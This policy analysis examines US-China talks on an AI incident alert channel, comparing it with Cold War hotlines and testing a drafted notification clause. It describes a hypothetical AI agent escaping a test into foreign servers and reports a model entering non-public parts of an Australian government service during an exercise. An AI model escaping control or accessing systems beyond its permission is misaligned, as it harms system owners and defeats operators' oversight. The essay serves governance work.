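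Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that official talks cover tests for abilities that affect national security, and ways to keep those abilities from non-state actors. They wanted standards bodies to handle the reliability of commercial products. They did not recommend an incident channel, although documents from both countries expected somebody to monitor AI systems after release. The two governments chose the channel anyway, and it is the most concrete thing they have agreed on.

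### What the two governments agreed about incidents

On 20 September, Bessent proposed a notification mechanism for, in his words, a situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI", eNCA reports. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the discussion did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

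Five days later the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council then used the same phrase, but with "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Neither sentence includes Bessent's national security threshold. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency, refers to "AI-related incidents", which sounds broader. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware, that is an AI-related incident, but an engineer might not call it an AI incident, because the chatbot did what its user asked.

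According to Newsroom America's summary of his 10 November speech, Bessent said he expected a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". "Promptly" is the only public indication of how fast a warning should come. "Serious" may be a lower threshold than a threat to national security, since an AI system could lose a lot of a company's data without threatening any state.

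The phrase "its models" raises a harder problem. If each government reports only on models from its own country, Washington would have no duty to tell Beijing about a Chinese model misbehaving in Texas, even if it noticed first. It is also unclear whose model it is when somebody in Brazil downloads Chinese weights, alters them and runs them on rented American computers.

Other questions have no public answer. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what the two sides would tell each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement says who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could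 mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

Kyle Chan of Brookings would start without settling all this. At a panel in October he proposed "selective sharing", in which officials first share limited information about incidents that worry them, including material that is already public, and add more over time. According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that he doubted there was enough data for anything like arms control and that he preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

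Chan's approach is quicker than drafting criteria, and nobody has to reveal a secret at the start. Its weakness is that an American official who heard nothing from Beijing for six months could not tell whether nothing had happened or Chinese officials had decided not to report something. LaRoche's criteria would make silence informative, but failing to report would then break a promise, which may be one reason both governments have kept the wording vague. A sensible compromise would be to start with Chan's approach and use the first few cases to draft a definition.

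### Lessons from older hotlines

People often compare the new channel with the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to send, decode and translate. The memorandum the two governments signed on 20 June 1963 was short, but its annex specified the circuits, their routes and the teletype machines at each end. The memorandum also required each government to make sure that messages reached its own leader promptly. The line carried text, not speech, so translators could work from an exact record.

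The memorandum did not define an emergency, but the line still worked because the leaders decided when to use it. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the Arab-Israeli war.

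An AI channel would probably start with lower-level officials who see reports of strange model behaviour every week. They could not send every report, so they would need a rule for choosing which to send. A closer precedent is the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which settled both what to report and what the reporting country should do next. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless.

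Washington's experience with Beijing has been worse. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, even though the two militaries had had a dedicated telephone link for about 15 years. China's defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

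Better equipment would not have helped in either case. Chinese officials may have wanted to show displeasure, or they may have had nothing to say until their leaders agreed on a position. An AI channel could allow for the second problem by having a duty officer confirm within an hour that a written message had arrived, without commenting on it. A considered answer could follow later. This would not prevent deliberate silence, but it would make it easier to recognise.

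The presidents also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI-controlled naval drone hit a Chinese ship, officials might be able to use either the military line or the AI line. They should decide in advance which one to use, because a message sent to economic officials on the AI line could take a long time to reach an admiral.

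### A draft definition and three incidents

Suppose negotiators wrote this clause, invented for illustration: "Each government will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system run from its territory is no longer under its operator's control and is having effects in another country." The table applies it to three cases.

| Case | Outside its operator's control? | Effects in another country? | Notice required? |
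|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese university's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, from Washington |
| A gang outside both countries uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital | No, because the gang is the operator | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company uses false accounts to distil an American model | No, because the model answers questions as designed | Yes | No |

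The clause best fits the case of the escaped agent, but even here Washington would probably want changes. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Because the clause refers to "another country" rather than "the other country", the United States might have had to tell China that an American AI had entered an ally's government system. American negotiators would therefore want the clause to cover only effects in China or the United States. Chinese negotiators might prefer the broader wording because they would learn more about American failures, but they might reconsider because many Chinese companies also run agents.

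They would also have to decide what "control" means. OpenAI had presumably not approved what its model did in Australia, but it may have been able to stop the model at any time. If control means being able to stop a system, the incident might not count. If it means that the system does only what its operator intended, many trivial errors would count, and the duty officers would soon ignore the alerts. Adding Bessent's word "serious" would help only if the two sides agreed on some examples of serious incidents.

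The 24-hour limit also has a gap, because it applies to governments and the clock would not start until the company told its government what had happened. Trump's negotiators could promise prompt notice only if American companies had to report incidents to the government, and he has resisted new rules of this kind. A day is a long time for an agent that can act in seconds, but investigators would need longer to find out why it escaped. The clause could require a brief notice within 24 hours, with a fuller report a month later. The notice would cover what the system was doing and where, and confirm that nobody had ordered an attack. Engineers could withhold the details of any software flaw until someone had fixed it.

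The attack on the hospital fails the test because the criminals have the model under control, yet criminal misuse is the subject on which the two governments agree most. Treating the developer as the operator would not solve this, because no developer controls an open-weight model after release, so every use of it abroad would qualify. Negotiators would do better to add a separate trigger, such as "or a non-state actor is using an AI system to cause serious harm to essential services". Washington would probably welcome that. Beijing might accept it for hospitals and power grids, but would resist any suggestion that a Chinese developer was responsible for what strangers did with its model.

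The duty to notify would have to change too. In this case the gang operates from neither country, and the American hospital knows about the attack before anyone in China does. A notice from Washington would therefore be a request for help tracing the gang or understanding the model, and the clause would need to specify whether Beijing had to answer.

Distillation falls outside the clause, and negotiators would be wise to keep it out. American officials might want to add the "unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities", but China's commerce ministry, which regards distillation as ordinary business, would refuse or ask for a concession on American restrictions in return. The matter is not urgent enough to justify the trouble, since American agencies say the campaigns have gone on since 2024. A theft of model weights would be different. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents from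 both countries describe it as a danger, and the owner plainly no longer controls a stolen copy. But Beijing would be very unlikely to report a theft through the channel if Chinese intelligence officers had committed it.

Even a good definition of an AI incident might cause an argument about who else could adopt it. On 23 October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that his spokesperson had described the UN as the main channel for governing AI and the talks with Washington as one pathway. China could take an agreed definition to the UN as a model for all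 countries. Washington, which rejects global governance of AI, might therefore prefer to keep the definition confidential or not to agree one at all.

### Testing whether the two sides have an agenda

Five things would show that the two governments had agreed on an agenda: matching texts in English and Chinese, definitions of the main terms, named officials, a date for the next session, and an intended output for that session. As of early December 2026, there is little record of most of them.

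The American and Chinese sentences from September come closest to agreed terms. They almost match in English, but the governments published them separately, not as a joint text with agreed versions in both languages. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Wang said after the visit that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The American sentence on the dialogue does not mention misuse. The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text.

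Neither government has published a definition of "incident", "human control" or "misuse". The name for the technology is also unsettled, so a lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" must involve a system far more capable than any now in use.

The governments have not publicly named anyone to lead the dialogue or respond on the channel. An American engineer who discovered an escaped AI agent could not tell from the public record whom to call in Beijing, or even in Washington.

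No date for the next working session has been made public. There is no public record of a dedicated session in November, and the presidents' planned meeting in Miami would not count as one.

The talks are meant to produce an incident channel, and progress on it is easy to check. The Moscow line opened on 30 August 1963, 71 days after the US and Soviet governments signed the memorandum. The Washington summit ended on 25 September 2026. By 5 December, 71 days later, neither the US nor China had announced that the AI channel was working. However, the 1963 negotiators had an advantage because they had agreed on the cable route and the machines before the governments signed.
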